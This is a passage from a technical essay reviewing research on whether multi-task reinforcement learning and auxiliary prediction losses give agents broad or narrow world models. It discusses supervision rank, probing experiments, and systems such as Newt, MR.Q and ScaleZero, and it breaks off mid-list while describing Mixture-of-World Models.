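All three agents did well in the environment they had trained in. When the researchers removed the balls, the first agent failed completely, the second did better, and the third did best. The third also coped with new colours and with boxes in place of balls. It was less affected by errors that accumulate over long plans. When the planning budget rose from 20 steps to 80, its performance stayed close to optimal, while the first agent's fell sharply. The three agents compared similarly in several Procgen games, which generate their levels at random.

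Training in more environments seems to have made the third agent's model narrower. The balls changed from one environment to the next while the route to the goal stayed the same, so depending on the balls became a disadvantage. If variety always made models more complete, we would expect the opposite. The evidence is indirect, because Alver and Precup inferred what the models had left out from how the agents behaved, and an agent may still represent the balls while ignoring them when it acts. They also acknowledge that each experiment involved a single task rather than a sequence of different ones, although their argument concerns lifelong learning.

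In *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied sequences of tasks. Their system adds variables to a Dreamer model as new tasks require them and learns a mask that selects the relevant ones for each task. Training favors a small mask whose selected variables predict the task's reward. In a simulated block-stacking task, linear probes could recover the positions and orientations of the blocks and the gripper from the selected variables, but not the size of the blocks. Removing the masking hurt generalization to new tasks more than removing either of the other two parts of the objective.

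These results show that the useful part of a model can grow task by task without becoming complete. But the system was designed to produce that outcome, and the mask is applied to a model that also learns to reconstruct its observations. The selected variables were also not quite sufficient, since probes could not recover from them whether the gripper was open or closed, which surely matters for stacking blocks.

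Feng and colleagues also allow for cases like the door. Their formal definition of the relevant variables includes those that affect the reward and any that affect those variables one step earlier, so it would include a lamp that controls a door. It would leave out a fuse that controls the lamp, although an agent might need to model the fuse to plan. A full task closure keeps adding the variables that affect those already included until there are none left to add.

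### How much realistic tasks leave out

A model of the ring can easily stay narrow because the ring has a variable that nothing else depends on. Realistic tasks may let a model leave out much less. The rewards of a household robot that cooks, cleans and fetches things depend on heat, water, friction, locks, batteries and what people are doing. Many other variables affect one of these, as the lamp affects the door. With enough tasks, the closure could include nearly everything the robot can influence.

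The number of rewards needed may also be smaller than the number of states suggests. Letcher and colleagues showed that if an action never has more than N possible outcomes, and we know which outcomes are possible, N − 1 generic rewards are enough to determine the dynamics from exact action values. Without that knowledge, 2N − 1 are enough. Every action on the ring has two possible outcomes, so one reward is enough if we know them and three if we don't, compared with the seven in the calculation above. In a deterministic environment, one generic reward is always enough. In experiments consistent with these results, they recovered the dynamics of a four-room gridworld almost perfectly from one goal when movement was deterministic, four when wind could push the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported.

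But these theorems hold only for "generic" rewards, which means almost every way of assigning numbers to states. If each state receives its own random number, for example, the reward nearly always distinguishes a lit lamp from a dark one. The rewards that people write usually depend on a few things and ignore the rest, and a reward for position alone is among the exceptions that the theorems exclude.

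Letcher and colleagues point out that adding random noise to a reward removes the exception. In theory even a tiny amount is enough, but the less noise there is, the more accurate the agent's values have to be. Suppose every action on the ring succeeds, and we add a bonus of 0.001 for each moment the lamp is lit. For a policy that ignores the lamp, the bonus changes the value of a state by at most 0.01. An error of 0.005 in the agent's values, which run as high as 10, could then hide the lamp completely.

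The same point weakens the argument from realistic tasks. A variable can affect a reward so slightly, so rarely or so much later that a model loses almost nothing by getting it wrong. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 moments away counts for less than 0.00003 of an immediate one. A broad family of tasks may therefore include most variables in its closure and still leave many only loosely constrained. We would have to measure how many for a particular family, because counting its tasks would not tell us.

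### General rules from a few rewards

The derivations above treat a model as a table whose entries can be wrong independently, but a neural network's errors are not independent. A network that has learned how the switch works at position 0 will probably predict that it works the same way at position 2, because one rule is easier to represent than four. A few rewards might therefore teach the network general rules that are accurate well beyond what the rewards require.

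Letcher and colleagues have the most striking evidence for this. They trained agents to move the tip of Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, to four positions, and then extracted a model from the agents' action values. The model was accurate about velocity as well as position. Policies trained only in this model did almost as well as possible on a new task, reaching a target velocity, although no training reward had depended on velocity. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, they trained one agent on four positions and another on four velocities. The two extracted models were nearly identical.

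However, velocity resembles the lamp with the door. An arm's velocity determines where the arm will be next, so an agent can't predict the value of a position goal without it. Velocity therefore belongs to the closure of the position tasks. Letcher and colleagues similarly limit their hypothesis to *dependent* variables, proposing that agents trained on a few local goals tend to encode accurate dynamics for all of them. Neither Reacher nor MountainCar has a variable like the original lamp, which the agent can change but which never affects a reward.

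Some of the accuracy may also come from the extraction method. When several models are compatible with the action values, the one P-learning finds depends partly on where it started. The two MountainCar models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, so they shared most of their errors. The agents may have learned the same slightly wrong model, as Letcher and colleagues suggest, or the extraction may have introduced the same errors into both. But the agents must have supplied much of the information, because in Reacher the better-performing agents yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

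These experiments make it plausible that a network needs far fewer rewards than a table to learn the variables its tasks depend on. But compactness works against modeling the original lamp. If the only training signals are rewards and values for position, learning a rule for the switch doesn't reduce any error, and a network with limited capacity can use that capacity for something else.

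## The case that training signals other than reward decide the matter

Besides learning from rewards and values, most modern agents train on a loss that does not depend on the task, such as the error in reconstructing their observations. On the third view, these losses and the agent's data mainly determine how much its world model covers, and the number of tasks is secondary.

An agent on the ring could learn how the lamp works without any task. Suppose it acts at random and trains to reconstruct its observations and predict its own next internal state. It must record whether the lamp is lit to reconstruct what it sees, and learn what the switch does to predict its next internal state. A reward for a lit lamp would then teach the model nothing new. Vakalis found this kind of redundancy in controlled tests.

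This can happen even if a variable isn't always visible. Vakalis gives the examples of an instruction shown once, which a model with memory can retain, and friction, which a model can infer from how things move.

### What each system learns to predict

The main systems in research on multi-task training differ in what they learn to predict. UniZero is a successor to MuZero built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Pu, Niu and colleagues adapted UniZero to many tasks as ScaleZero in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025). Newt is a multi-task version of TD-MPC2, which plans by trying out short sequences of actions in its model. MR.Q learns to make similar predictions but doesn't plan with them.

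| System | Training targets | How it uses the model to act |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Reward, value, policy | Tree search |
| UniZero, ScaleZero | Reward, value, policy, next internal state | Tree search |
| TD-MPC2, Newt | Reward, value, next internal state | Search over short action sequences |
| Dreamer | Observation, reward, whether the episode continues, next internal state | Trains a policy inside the model |
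| MR.Q | Reward, value, whether the episode ends, next internal state | Doesn't plan; the predictions only shape its internal state |

Only MuZero is trained solely on rewards and targets derived from them. If a multi-task Dreamer or Newt had a broad model, that wouldn't show that the tasks made it broad, because the same losses might have produced an equally broad model from a single task. To separate the two effects, we would have to train agents on one task and on many, with and without the prediction losses, using comparable data.

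*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) uses a design that avoids part of this problem. Before its Dreamer models adapt to a task, task rewards train only a separate reward predictor and policy. These rewards don't affect the world model or the policy that explores the environment, so everything the world model has learned by that point comes from other signals.

The model-free agents of Letcher and colleagues had no prediction loss, but their knowledge of the environment still improved as the number of goals increased. The number of tasks can therefore matter a great deal when an agent has no other source of information about the dynamics.

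### Why latent prediction is weaker than reconstruction

The two kinds of prediction loss in the table affect narrowness differently. A reconstruction loss penalizes a model for leaving out the lamp, but a latent prediction loss may not. Its target is an internal state that the network itself computes, so a network that records only position is not penalized.

A model trained to predict its own next internal state may even do better by leaving out the lamp. Suppose the state includes a number that is 1 when the lamp is lit and 0 when it is dark. A press fails to light the lamp one time in ten, so the best single prediction after a press in the dark is 0.9, with an average squared error of 0.09. Leaving out the lamp removes this error. By the same logic, an internal state that never changed would remove all error, a failure known as collapse.

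Newt reduces the risk of collapse by treating the internal state computed from the next observation as a fixed target. Training can then improve the prediction but can't directly simplify the target. An untrained network's internal state usually depends a little on everything in its input, so some information about the lamp may survive training, but the loss doesn't guarantee this. A latent prediction loss is therefore weaker evidence of a broad model than a reconstruction loss.

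### The effect of data

*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) gives good support to the claim about data. Hansen and Wang trained a model similar to Dreamer 4, a recent version of Dreamer, on video and actions from 200 simulated control tasks. The first phase of training used no rewards, so the tasks contributed only environments and recorded behaviour. The model's errors were concentrated in situations that were rare in the data.

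The original data was very uneven, with 26% of the frames coming from 20 tasks and only 0.7% from another 20. Hansen and Wang then trained the model further, sampling all the tasks equally, which made its predictions more accurate and more responsive to the agent's actions.

In another experiment, they fine-tuned the model on 20 tasks, ten of them new, using 50 recorded episodes per task. They kept the losses, tasks and number of episodes the same and varied only who or what produced the recordings. On the new tasks, an agent planning with the model scored 0.16 out of 1 if the recordings showed an agent doing nothing, 0.23 if they showed random actions, and 0.36 if they showed either an expert agent or a human player.

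Hansen and Wang didn't vary the number of tasks, so this is evidence that data matter, but the number of tasks may matter too. The effects of data and tasks are also hard to separate in an agent that gathers its own data. On the ring, an agent rewarded only for being at position 0 soon learns to press the switch only there. If it also has to light the lamp, it will press the switch in other positions, and its model can then learn from those presses through a reconstruction loss. An extra task can therefore broaden a model even if the task's reward never enters the model's loss.

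### Newt and its 200 tasks

Hansen, Su and Wang (2025), in *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, trained a single agent, Newt, on 200 tasks at once. Their benchmark, MMBench, covers ten domains, including robot manipulation, walking, mazes and Atari games. Of the tasks, 159 already existed, 22 are new tasks or variants in existing domains, and 19 are new arcade-style games. Each task comes with 10 to 40 demonstrations and a written instruction, which Newt receives as input. In most experiments, Newt observed a list of numbers describing the state rather than an image.

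Newt trained first on the demonstrations and then on 100 million steps of its own experience, or 500,000 per task. It averaged 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, ahead of PPO and FastTD3, two agents without a world model. TD-MPC2 agents trained separately on each task averaged 0.65 with the same total experience.

Newt's loss weights latent prediction at 20, and reward and value prediction at 0.1 each. The errors are on different scales, so these weights don't measure each term's influence on the model, but latent prediction is evidently more than a minor addition.

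Hansen and colleagues also tested how far ahead the model could predict. Newt normally plans three steps ahead and replans at every step, but in this test it had to make a longer plan and carry it out without further observations. It kept an average of 24% of its usual performance after 48 steps in four tasks, and 60% after 24 steps in four others. The model was therefore still somewhat useful well beyond the three steps it trained on, although its accuracy clearly declined. But the researchers measured performance by each task's own reward, so the test couldn't detect errors about anything that doesn't affect reward.

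The experiments can't show whether Newt's model gained its knowledge from the 200 tasks or from latent prediction. Hansen and colleagues varied the network size, the instructions, the use of demonstrations and whether the agent planned, but they didn't remove the latent prediction loss. They also note that the structure of the learned internal states, and so of the learned dynamics, is not well understood.

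### Prediction losses without planning

*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the success of agents like Newt comes mainly from the internal states that their prediction losses produce, not from planning. The paper tests this with MR.Q, which extends TD3, a standard model-free agent, by adding an encoder, a network that turns observations into internal states. MR.Q trains the encoder with prediction losses, then learns values and a policy from those states in the usual model-free way.

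With 10 million steps of experience, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten MMBench domains. It was also ahead in longer runs of up to 50 million steps. When the researchers trained both agents on all 200 tasks together, MR.Q learned faster, scoring 0.11 against Newt's 0.08 after 2 million steps, but the two finished with similar scores.

To test how much the prediction losses matter, Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared MR.Q with TD3 in four of the domains. The TD3 agent had no learned encoder and received the state and an encoding of the instruction directly. MR.Q did better in three domains and about equally well in the fourth. However, TD3 lacked both the learned encoder and the prediction losses, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to the losses.

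MR.Q's internal states also varied along more independent dimensions. In MuJoCo, for instance, 66 dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance, compared with 15 for TD3. The extra dimensions may make the value function easier to learn, but their number doesn't measure how much the agent knows about its environment, because an encoder can spread the same information over more dimensions.

More surprisingly, plain TD3 matched or beat Newt in all four domains, even though it trains only on reward and lacks Newt's world model, latent prediction and planning. This partly conflicts with Hansen and colleagues' finding that Newt outperformed FastTD3, a modern implementation of TD3, over 100 million steps on all 200 tasks. They also found that planning improved Newt's performance in most domains. The two papers used different amounts of training, groupings of tasks and versions of TD3, any of which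 could explain the disagreement.

None of these comparisons measured what the agents knew about variables that their rewards ignore. The comparisons support the claim that prediction losses help an agent learn, but whether these losses also make its model broad depends on the type of loss and the data.

### Whether many tasks lead designers to add prediction losses

Even if prediction losses are what broaden a model, training on many tasks could still be an indirect cause. If reward alone doesn't scale to many tasks, developers who want general agents will add general prediction losses, which will make their models less narrow as a side effect.

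Developers' choices give this argument some support. Hansen and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could scale to larger networks and more data and handle very different observations and rewards. They chose TD-MPC2, which already had a latent prediction loss. ScaleZero has one too. When Newt and MR.Q learn from images, they also use DINOv2, a vision network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of images. Its visual features don't depend on the agents' rewards, although they don't capture the effects of the agents' actions.

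Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested prediction losses in a simpler setting. They trained PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, to control two simulated bodies, using networks of four sizes, with and without internal states shaped by prediction. PPO performed better with the predictions at every size, and without them larger networks brought little or no benefit. This suggests that reward alone may be too weak a signal to make good use of a large network.

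But each of these PPO agents had only one task. If prediction losses help that much with a single task, developers have a reason to use them in single-purpose agents too, and the number of tasks explains less. UniZero already had its latent prediction loss before Pu and colleagues adapted it to many tasks, so the multi-task setting didn't lead them to add one. The loss wasn't enough to prevent UniZero from then failing on some of the games in a set of eight, and they responded by changing the network's architecture while keeping the loss.

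The TD3 result is a more direct problem for the argument, because training on reward alone scaled as well as Newt in those four domains. It is only a partial counterexample, since the simulator gave the agent a compact description of the state. An agent that had to learn from images might also need other training signals. The image experiments by Obando-Ceron and colleagues don't settle this, because they used DINOv2 and so didn't test an agent that learned visual features from reward alone.

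Adding a prediction loss also doesn't guarantee a broad model. The losses that Newt and ScaleZero use don't require a model to represent a variable that has no effect on reward, as the lamp example shows. Hansen and colleagues even consider it an advantage that models without reconstruction focus on what matters for control. The indirect argument is stronger for systems like Dreamer, whose loss does penalize leaving out such variables. For the others, it supports only the claim that developers tend to choose methods that might retain more than the tasks require.

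## Controlled tests of what each added reward teaches a model

Agents like Newt learn from so many signals at once that it is hard to tell which one led the model to learn a given variable. Vakalis built small environments with known variables and trained models in the style of DreamerV3, changing one training signal at a time. The aim was to find out how many of the variables required by a family of tasks end up in the model's internal state.

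### Counting variables and targets

The task closure, the set of variables that a family of tasks requires, is hard to work out in an ordinary environment, but Vakalis built environments where it is known from the start.

Supervision rank is the number of independent quantities that the training targets require a model to predict. On the ring, rewards for position have a supervision rank of at most three, no matter how many there are. Adding a reward for a lit lamp can raise the rank to four.

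In the main experiments, each target is a weighted sum of the closure variables. If L is the list of variables, U the table of weights and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the variables vary separately and together, then the targets are UᵀL and

supervision rank = rank(UᵀΣU).

For two variables x and y that vary independently, the targets x + y, x − y and 3x have rank two, because any two of them determine the third. The formula includes the covariance matrix because a model can't learn from a variable that never changes in its data. If every recording showed the lamp off, a reward for a lit lamp would always be 0 and add nothing to the rank.

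Training still adds the errors on all the targets into a single number. That number is small only if every prediction is accurate, so a single loss can impose several independent constraints.

### Reading variables out of a frozen model

The main environment renders four slowly changing variables as a 64 by 64 pixel image, along with a distractor that varies much more. A linear function of the pixels recovers about 85% of the variance of the four variables, so the information is in the data. But the distractor dominates the image, so a reconstruction loss favours encoding it.

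To find out what a trained model contains, Vakalis freezes it and fits a linear probe, a regression that estimates each variable from the model's internal state. The probe is scored by R², the share of a variable's variance that it explains on new data. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A variable counts as present if its score is clearly higher than in comparison models trained on reconstruction alone or on shuffled targets.

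Dreamer's internal state consists of a memory that carries over from step to step and a code that captures the current observation. When the output network that predicted the targets could read both, it relied on the memory, and the four variables did not appear in the code. Vakalis therefore let the output network read only the code, and probed only the code. With this restriction, increasing the weight on the targets raised the recovered variance from 0.547 to 0.877. In a version with two variables, shuffling the targets across examples removed the effect. A standard Dreamer has no such restriction, so these experiments show what targets can add to the code when the output network cannot read the memory.

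### From one target to four

In the first comparison, a model trained on a single value target, a fixed weighted sum of the four variables, recovered 9.9% of their variance. A matched model trained on all four variables recovered 76.5%.

The low figure is roughly what we should expect. If the four variables are independent and vary equally, a single weighted sum accounts for a quarter of their total variance. The model recovered 0.487 of the sum's variance, and 0.487 of a quarter is 0.12. So the value target taught the model about as much as one number could, although imperfectly. When the reward depended on the distractor instead, the model recovered 0.874 of the distractor's variance, so the value signal could clearly shape the code.

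These two models also differed in how the targets were encoded and in the form of the output network. A cleaner test kept the setup fixed and varied only the number of independent targets. The model learned as many variables as it had targets, from one to four. Increasing the weight on a single target still taught it only one variable.

The pattern was the same when the targets went through the model's value head, which normally predicts future reward. Averaged over three runs, the recovered variance rose from 0.110 with one target to 0.272, 0.469 and 0.545 with two, three and four. This was about 70 to 76% of the recovery through a separate output network, but both methods installed the same number of variables.

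Part of this result follows from the mathematics, since linear targets of rank two can't constrain more than two directions in the internal state. The experiment also showed that the networks learned every direction the targets covered, and that the remaining directions stayed near the level of reconstruction alone. The one partial exception was a run with two targets, in which a variable that neither target covered also passed some versions of the threshold. The total value loss grew with the number of targets, which makes the sizes of the four scores harder to compare. The control with extra weight suggests that this growth doesn't explain how many variables passed the threshold.

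These findings fit the algebra for several rewards and give some support to both sides of the argument about tasks. Four targets were enough to install all four variables, as we would expect if training on many tasks forces a full model. But the targets had to be independent, and more training pressure from a single target did not make the model any broader. Both results support the view that a model can serve many tasks and stay narrow.

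### When one task requires several variables

The match between targets and variables holds only when the targets are weighted sums. A reward for being close to a point on a plane is a single number, but predicting it everywhere requires knowing both coordinates. Vakalis acknowledges that one nonlinear reward can supply several directions at once, and treats how to measure supervision rank in such cases as an open problem.

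Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the area of a triangle. The networks saw only arbitrary city labels and the answers, never the coordinates. A linear probe could still recover both coordinates of the cities from most networks trained on a single type of question. Networks could not learn one type, whether two line segments cross, on its own, but they could learn it alongside any other type.

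In Park's experiments, networks trained on two or three types of question still arranged the cities internally in more similar ways than networks trained on one, even when they shared no question types. This is some evidence that extra tasks push different networks towards the same model. But every task was about location, and the cities had no property that, like the lamp, was irrelevant to every answer.

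*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) studies a setting closer to the linear one. Its networks received noisy observations of a hidden point and, for each task, had to output which side of a boundary the point was on. Because the data are noisy, an ideal network's confidence in each answer reveals the point's distance from that boundary. On a plane, the distances from two boundaries that aren't parallel determine the point's position. By the same reasoning, the paper proves that an optimal network must encode an estimate of every hidden variable if there are at least as many tasks as variables and the boundaries point in enough different directions.

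The trained networks behaved much as the theorem predicts. Probes recovered the variables poorly when there were fewer tasks than variables and well once there were as many tasks as variables, although recurrent networks improved more gradually when there were many variables. The networks learned from correct answers and did not act or plan, so the result is about what representations contain. For tasks that each test one direction, it still independently supports the count that Vakalis found.

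### What other signals supply, and what they miss

In another environment, Vakalis made all four variables plainly visible in every image. A model trained on reconstruction alone learned all four, and adding one value target or a full set of them taught it no more. In every paired run, a model with a single value target also earned at least 90% as much reward as a model with the full set. This supports the view that training signals other than reward determine how broad a world model becomes. The environment with the distractor limits that conclusion, because the model there also trained on reconstruction with the variables in the image, yet extra targets made a large difference.

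Memory and inference over time could also replace rewards. Models retained a cue that was visible only early in an episode regardless of their training target, although they retained less of it as the delay grew. In another environment, a model trained without rewards inferred a hidden constant from how the system responded to actions. Masking the actions removed this ability.

General prediction was not always enough, however. In one environment, each episode had its own coefficient that set how strongly one signal's current value depended on its previous value. The coefficient could not be determined from a single frame, but a simple formula applied to successive frames recovered it with an R² of 0.81. Five models trained to predict the next token, a small piece of the encoded observations, did not learn it. Probes for the coefficient did no better than shuffled controls at any point in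 the episode or in any part of the state that Vakalis tested.

The likely reason is that even a perfect estimate of the coefficient from past observations would have reduced the next-token loss by only 0.32 to 0.35%. When Vakalis added an output that predicted the coefficient directly, one model learned it well, with an R² of 0.78. A second model memorized the training episodes instead, and learned the coefficient in a form that generalized only after Vakalis increased the weight on the new target tenfold. More weight on a target can therefore help a model learn the quantity it specifies, but doesn't add other quantities to learn.

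This result counts against relying on general prediction losses to make a model broad. A model can learn a variable from a task that depends on it, even when a general loss barely rewards learning that variable. But the evidence is exploratory. Vakalis ran the analysis in a single environment after a planned test had failed, and the successful training involved only two runs.

Small numbers of runs are a particular concern here because chance can decide whether a model learns a variable. In a different experiment, Vakalis trained 20 models at one borderline setting, varying only their random starting conditions. Nine learned the variable well enough to pass the threshold.

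### The learning algorithm matters too

Two agents can also learn different things from the same reward. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) trained two agents to reach a goal in a maze of branching corridors. One used DQN, which learns the value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. The other used PPO, which adjusts its policy directly and learns values mainly to help with that. The networks were identical except for their outputs, and both agents solved the maze.

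The researchers then compared the networks' internal states at different places in the maze. DQN tended to have similar states at places that were equivalent by symmetry, such as matching points in two mirror-image branches, even where the best moves were different. PPO tended to have similar states at places where the best move was the same, even if one was much farther from the goal.

Only 5% of the pairs of places with the same best move were also equivalent by symmetry, so overlap between the two groupings can't explain PPO's pattern. DQN also learns from stored experience, while PPO learns from what its current policy has just done. To test whether this was the cause, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent that learned values, like DQN, from fresh experience, like PPO. Its internal states resembled DQN's, so what the agent learned to predict seems to matter more than how it gathered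 its data. However, the study measured only how similar the internal states were, and a probe might still tell apart two places with similar states.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found a related difference within PPO. They compared agents that used one network for both policy and values with agents that used a separate network for each. In the Procgen games, separating the networks reduced the information linking one moment to the next by 96% in the policy network and more than quadrupled it in the value network. Learning values appears to preserve more about the dynamics than learning a policy does. MuZero trains one hidden state on both, and neither study tested an agent that plans with a model, so we don't know how training on both affects what that state preserves.

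An algorithm can also fail to learn a variable that its reward depends on. In *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), an agent chooses about half of the digits in a binary sequence and, in one task, earns a reward if the final number is divisible by three. To play well, it has to keep track of the remainder. With a simple algorithm called A2C, the agent did little better than random play, and a probe found almost no information about the remainder in its internal state. With PPO and the same network, the agent earned 96% of the best achievable reward, and its internal state contained much of the information about the remainder. Five times as much training brought A2C close to PPO on this task but did not help it on another.

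Allchin then trained PPO agents on 153 randomly generated tasks of this kind. On 106 of them, the agents failed to learn the hidden state adequately, although the network was able to represent it. They still earned at least 85% of the best achievable reward on only two of those 106. This fits the theorems about capable agents, since agents rarely succeeded without adequately learning the hidden state. It also shows that the theorems don't establish what training will produce, because the agents often learned neither the task nor the state.

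### Containing a variable and predicting its changes

A probe tests whether the internal state contains a variable, but a planner also needs to know how actions will change that variable. For example, the dead-switch model could correctly record whether the lamp is lit, and a probe for the lamp would give it a perfect score. Vakalis says the experiments cover only what the state contains, so they don't show that four targets would teach a model accurate dynamics for four variables.

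Even in very simple environments, an agent can earn high rewards while its world model predicts poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained Dreamer and TD-MPC2 to control a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a two-jointed arm. Both agents earned high rewards, and probes generally recovered positions accurately from their internal states. But when the models had to predict several steps ahead without new observations, their predictions soon diverged from what happened. For the pole on a cart, the predictions of models that learned from images went wrong within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Velocities were harder to recover than positions, which probably explains part of the failure.

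A model can also represent a variable in a form that a planner can't use well. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a model that plans by reducing the distance between its predicted internal state and that of a goal image. On a block-pushing task, the main probe scores differed by at most 0.03, while the success rate ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. The versions contained nearly the same information but arranged it differently, so distance was a better guide to progress in some than in others. Dreamer and MuZero don't plan by distance, so this failure may not affect them.

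A companion paper, *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence* (Vakalis, 2026), reports the same problem in agents trained on many tasks. It examines five sizes of TD-MPC2, all trained on 80 tasks, on a single task in which a simulated cheetah has to run. The error in predicted reward was small at every size, between 0.028 and 0.091. The error in the predicted internal state ranged from 0.28 to 2.62, on a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1. The largest model made the worst predictions and earned almost no reward. On four other training tasks, it planned competently and predicted much more accurately.

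## Whether a multi-task agent learns one model or several

The largest TD-MPC2 network predicted far more accurately on four of its training tasks than on a fifth, although the same weights produced all the predictions. A network can learn a separate narrow model for each task within one set of weights and select among them by the task's label or by what the agent sees. In that case, training on more tasks could give the network more models without making any of them broader.

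Suppose a network trains on the ring with two rewards, one for being at position 0 and one for a lit lamp, and receives a label for the current task. It might learn one model that tracks both the position and the lamp. It might instead learn two models, one for each label. Under the "position" label it would predict movement and predict that the switch does nothing, and under the "lamp" label it would predict the lamp and ignore position. Either network would perform both tasks perfectly, so we can't tell from training scores whether a network learned one model or two.

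In the counting argument, seven independent rewards determine the ring's dynamics only if the same model has to give correct values for all seven. If each reward has its own model, adding an eighth task doesn't change the first seven models. The theorem of Richens and colleagues still holds in that case because it concerns only the agent's choices, but an agent with a separate model for every goal would never plan with the recovered model as a whole.

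### Many games, many sets of dynamics

Extra tasks also constrain a model less when each has its own environment. If an agent trains on visibly different rings, each with its own failure rates and a reward for position, every new ring adds another 24 undetermined numbers about its lamp.

The 26 Atari games in a common benchmark are a similar case. Pong and Seaquest have different dynamics, and the screen shows which game is running, so mastering Seaquest doesn't require a more accurate model of Pong. Pu and colleagues likewise assume in their theoretical analysis that no state belongs to more than one task. In practice, training on one game may still improve predictions in another, for instance if the network learns that objects tend to keep moving. But this depends on which rules the network happens to generalize, and the rewards in one game can't reveal errors in the model of another.

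Several rewards in one environment are different. Pu and colleagues also use 18 control tasks, which involve only nine simulated bodies. A two-legged walker, for example, has to stand, walk or run. The walker moves according to the same physics in all three tasks, so a shared model of it would have to satisfy all three rewards. Tasks like these could broaden a model in the way the counting argument describes. (Newt's 200 tasks include both kinds.)

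### When tasks interfere

Training one network on many tasks can also go wrong, and how it goes wrong might reveal how much the tasks share. *UniZero* (2024) reported that one agent trained on eight Atari games did better than eight agents trained separately, averaging 0.46 compared with 0.32 on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. The comparison wasn't equal, because the multi-task network had twelve transformer layers and the standard single-task network had two.

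When Pu and colleagues later trained UniZero on the same eight games, it learned Pong and Hero steadily, but on Seaquest and Chopper Command it improved for a while and then collapsed. During the collapse, they measured three changes inside the network:

- More neurons became dormant, meaning that their activity fell below a small threshold.
- The latent norm, the average length of the internal state treated as a vector, grew out of control.
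- The effective rank of the activations fell, meaning that they varied along fewer independent directions.

These changes accompanied the drop in scores, but that doesn't establish what caused it. Pu and colleagues blame interference between the games, partly because the easy games dominated the updates to the shared weights. A task's gradient, g, gives the direction in which changing the weights would alter its loss the fastest. They measure the conflict between tasks i and j as

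conflict(i, j) = − (gᵢ · gⱼ) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖gⱼ‖),

and report the highest value for any pair. The measure is 1 if the gradients point in opposite directions, so that a small step that helps one task harms the other, and 0 if they are perpendicular.

A difference in normalization may explain why the two papers disagree. The original UniZero used SimNorm, which divides the internal state into groups of eight positive numbers, with each group summing to one. This keeps the latent norm below 10 in the Atari networks. In the failing version the norm grew uncontrollably, which suggests that it used a different normalization, although Pu and colleagues list SimNorm as part of UniZero. They also found that SimNorm prevented the collapse but somewhat lowered the final scores.

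They tried several other remedies. Giving the network a task label helped little on the harder games, and changing the image encoder made no significant difference. Correcting the gradients directly helped on some games but made each training step about 40% slower. The largest gain came from mixture-of-experts layers, which replace one block of a transformer layer with several parallel blocks, called experts. In ScaleZero, a small router sends each input to one of eight experts, and a ninth, shared expert processes every input.

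The table compares one ScaleZero agent per benchmark with UniZero agents trained separately on each task.

| Benchmark | Separate UniZero agents | One ScaleZero agent |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games, mean score | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 26 Atari games, median score | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 18 control tasks, mean return | 787.2 | 769.7 |
| 18 control tasks, median return | 875.1 | 887.3 |

On four text adventure games, ScaleZero matched the separate agents on three and scored 280 against 295 on the fourth. (The paper's tables disagree about whether this version used experts.)

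ScaleZero had a higher mean but a lower median on Atari, so its advantage came from a minority of games, and it did poorly on a few, such as Private Eye. A single UniZero agent trained on all 26 games had a mean of 0.31 and a median of 0.16, so ScaleZero raised the mean without improving the median. ScaleZero's transformer also had about 255 million parameters, compared with 57 million in the multi-task UniZero. It used only about 56 million for any one input, but the improvement could still come from the extra parameters as well as from keeping the games separate.

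Control tasks with the same body did not gain the most from joint training, though we might expect them to if they benefited from a shared model. Fourteen of the 18 control tasks share a body with at least one other task, and ScaleZero beat the separate agents on three of these, tied on two and did worse on nine, including all three walker tasks. On the four tasks with a body of their own, it did better on two and worse on two. This is weak evidence, because many of the differences are small and each result averages only two runs. ScaleZero also gives every control task its own encoder and output networks, which may have made it harder for the network to use the physics the tasks share.

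### How far experts keep tasks apart

Pu and colleagues analysed how the router assigned inputs to experts, but only for the eight-game suite. For each game, they measured the entropy of the router's assignments in the last layer. With eight experts, this is 3 bits if the router uses all of them equally and 0 if it always uses the same one. The entropy fell during training, so the router came to rely on fewer experts for each game. Entropy would also fall if the router sent every game to the same expert, so they also compared assignments between games, and they report that the experts became specialized.

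The specialization must be learned, because if each of the eight games were assigned an expert at random, at least two would share one 99.8% of the time. Once the router has learned to separate two games, their conflict in the specialized experts is close to zero. This is partly true by definition, since a game has no gradient on an expert it doesn't use.

Conflict remained in the rest of the network. The shared expert had far more of it than any specialized expert, and conflict at the output of the image encoder was about as high as in a network without experts. ScaleZero therefore falls between the two extremes, with some weights used for every game and others used mostly for a few. The routing analysis doesn't show how the network divides its knowledge of dynamics, because the same experts also help predict rewards, values and policies.

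A second method in the same paper trains a common network on all the control tasks, then freezes it and adds small sets of weights for the tasks that remain unsolved. This matched the performance of the separate agents with 28.5% fewer steps than the standard ScaleZero. The frozen weights kept their influence on the later tasks, but this is weak evidence of sharing. The network couldn't have abandoned those weights, because the method allowed their influence to vary only between 0.8 and 1.2 times its original strength.

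Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-World Models*, separate the tasks more deliberately. Their system, MoW, extends STORM, a single-task agent that, like Dreamer, reconstructs its observations and learns by practising inside its model. MoW has three levels of sharing:

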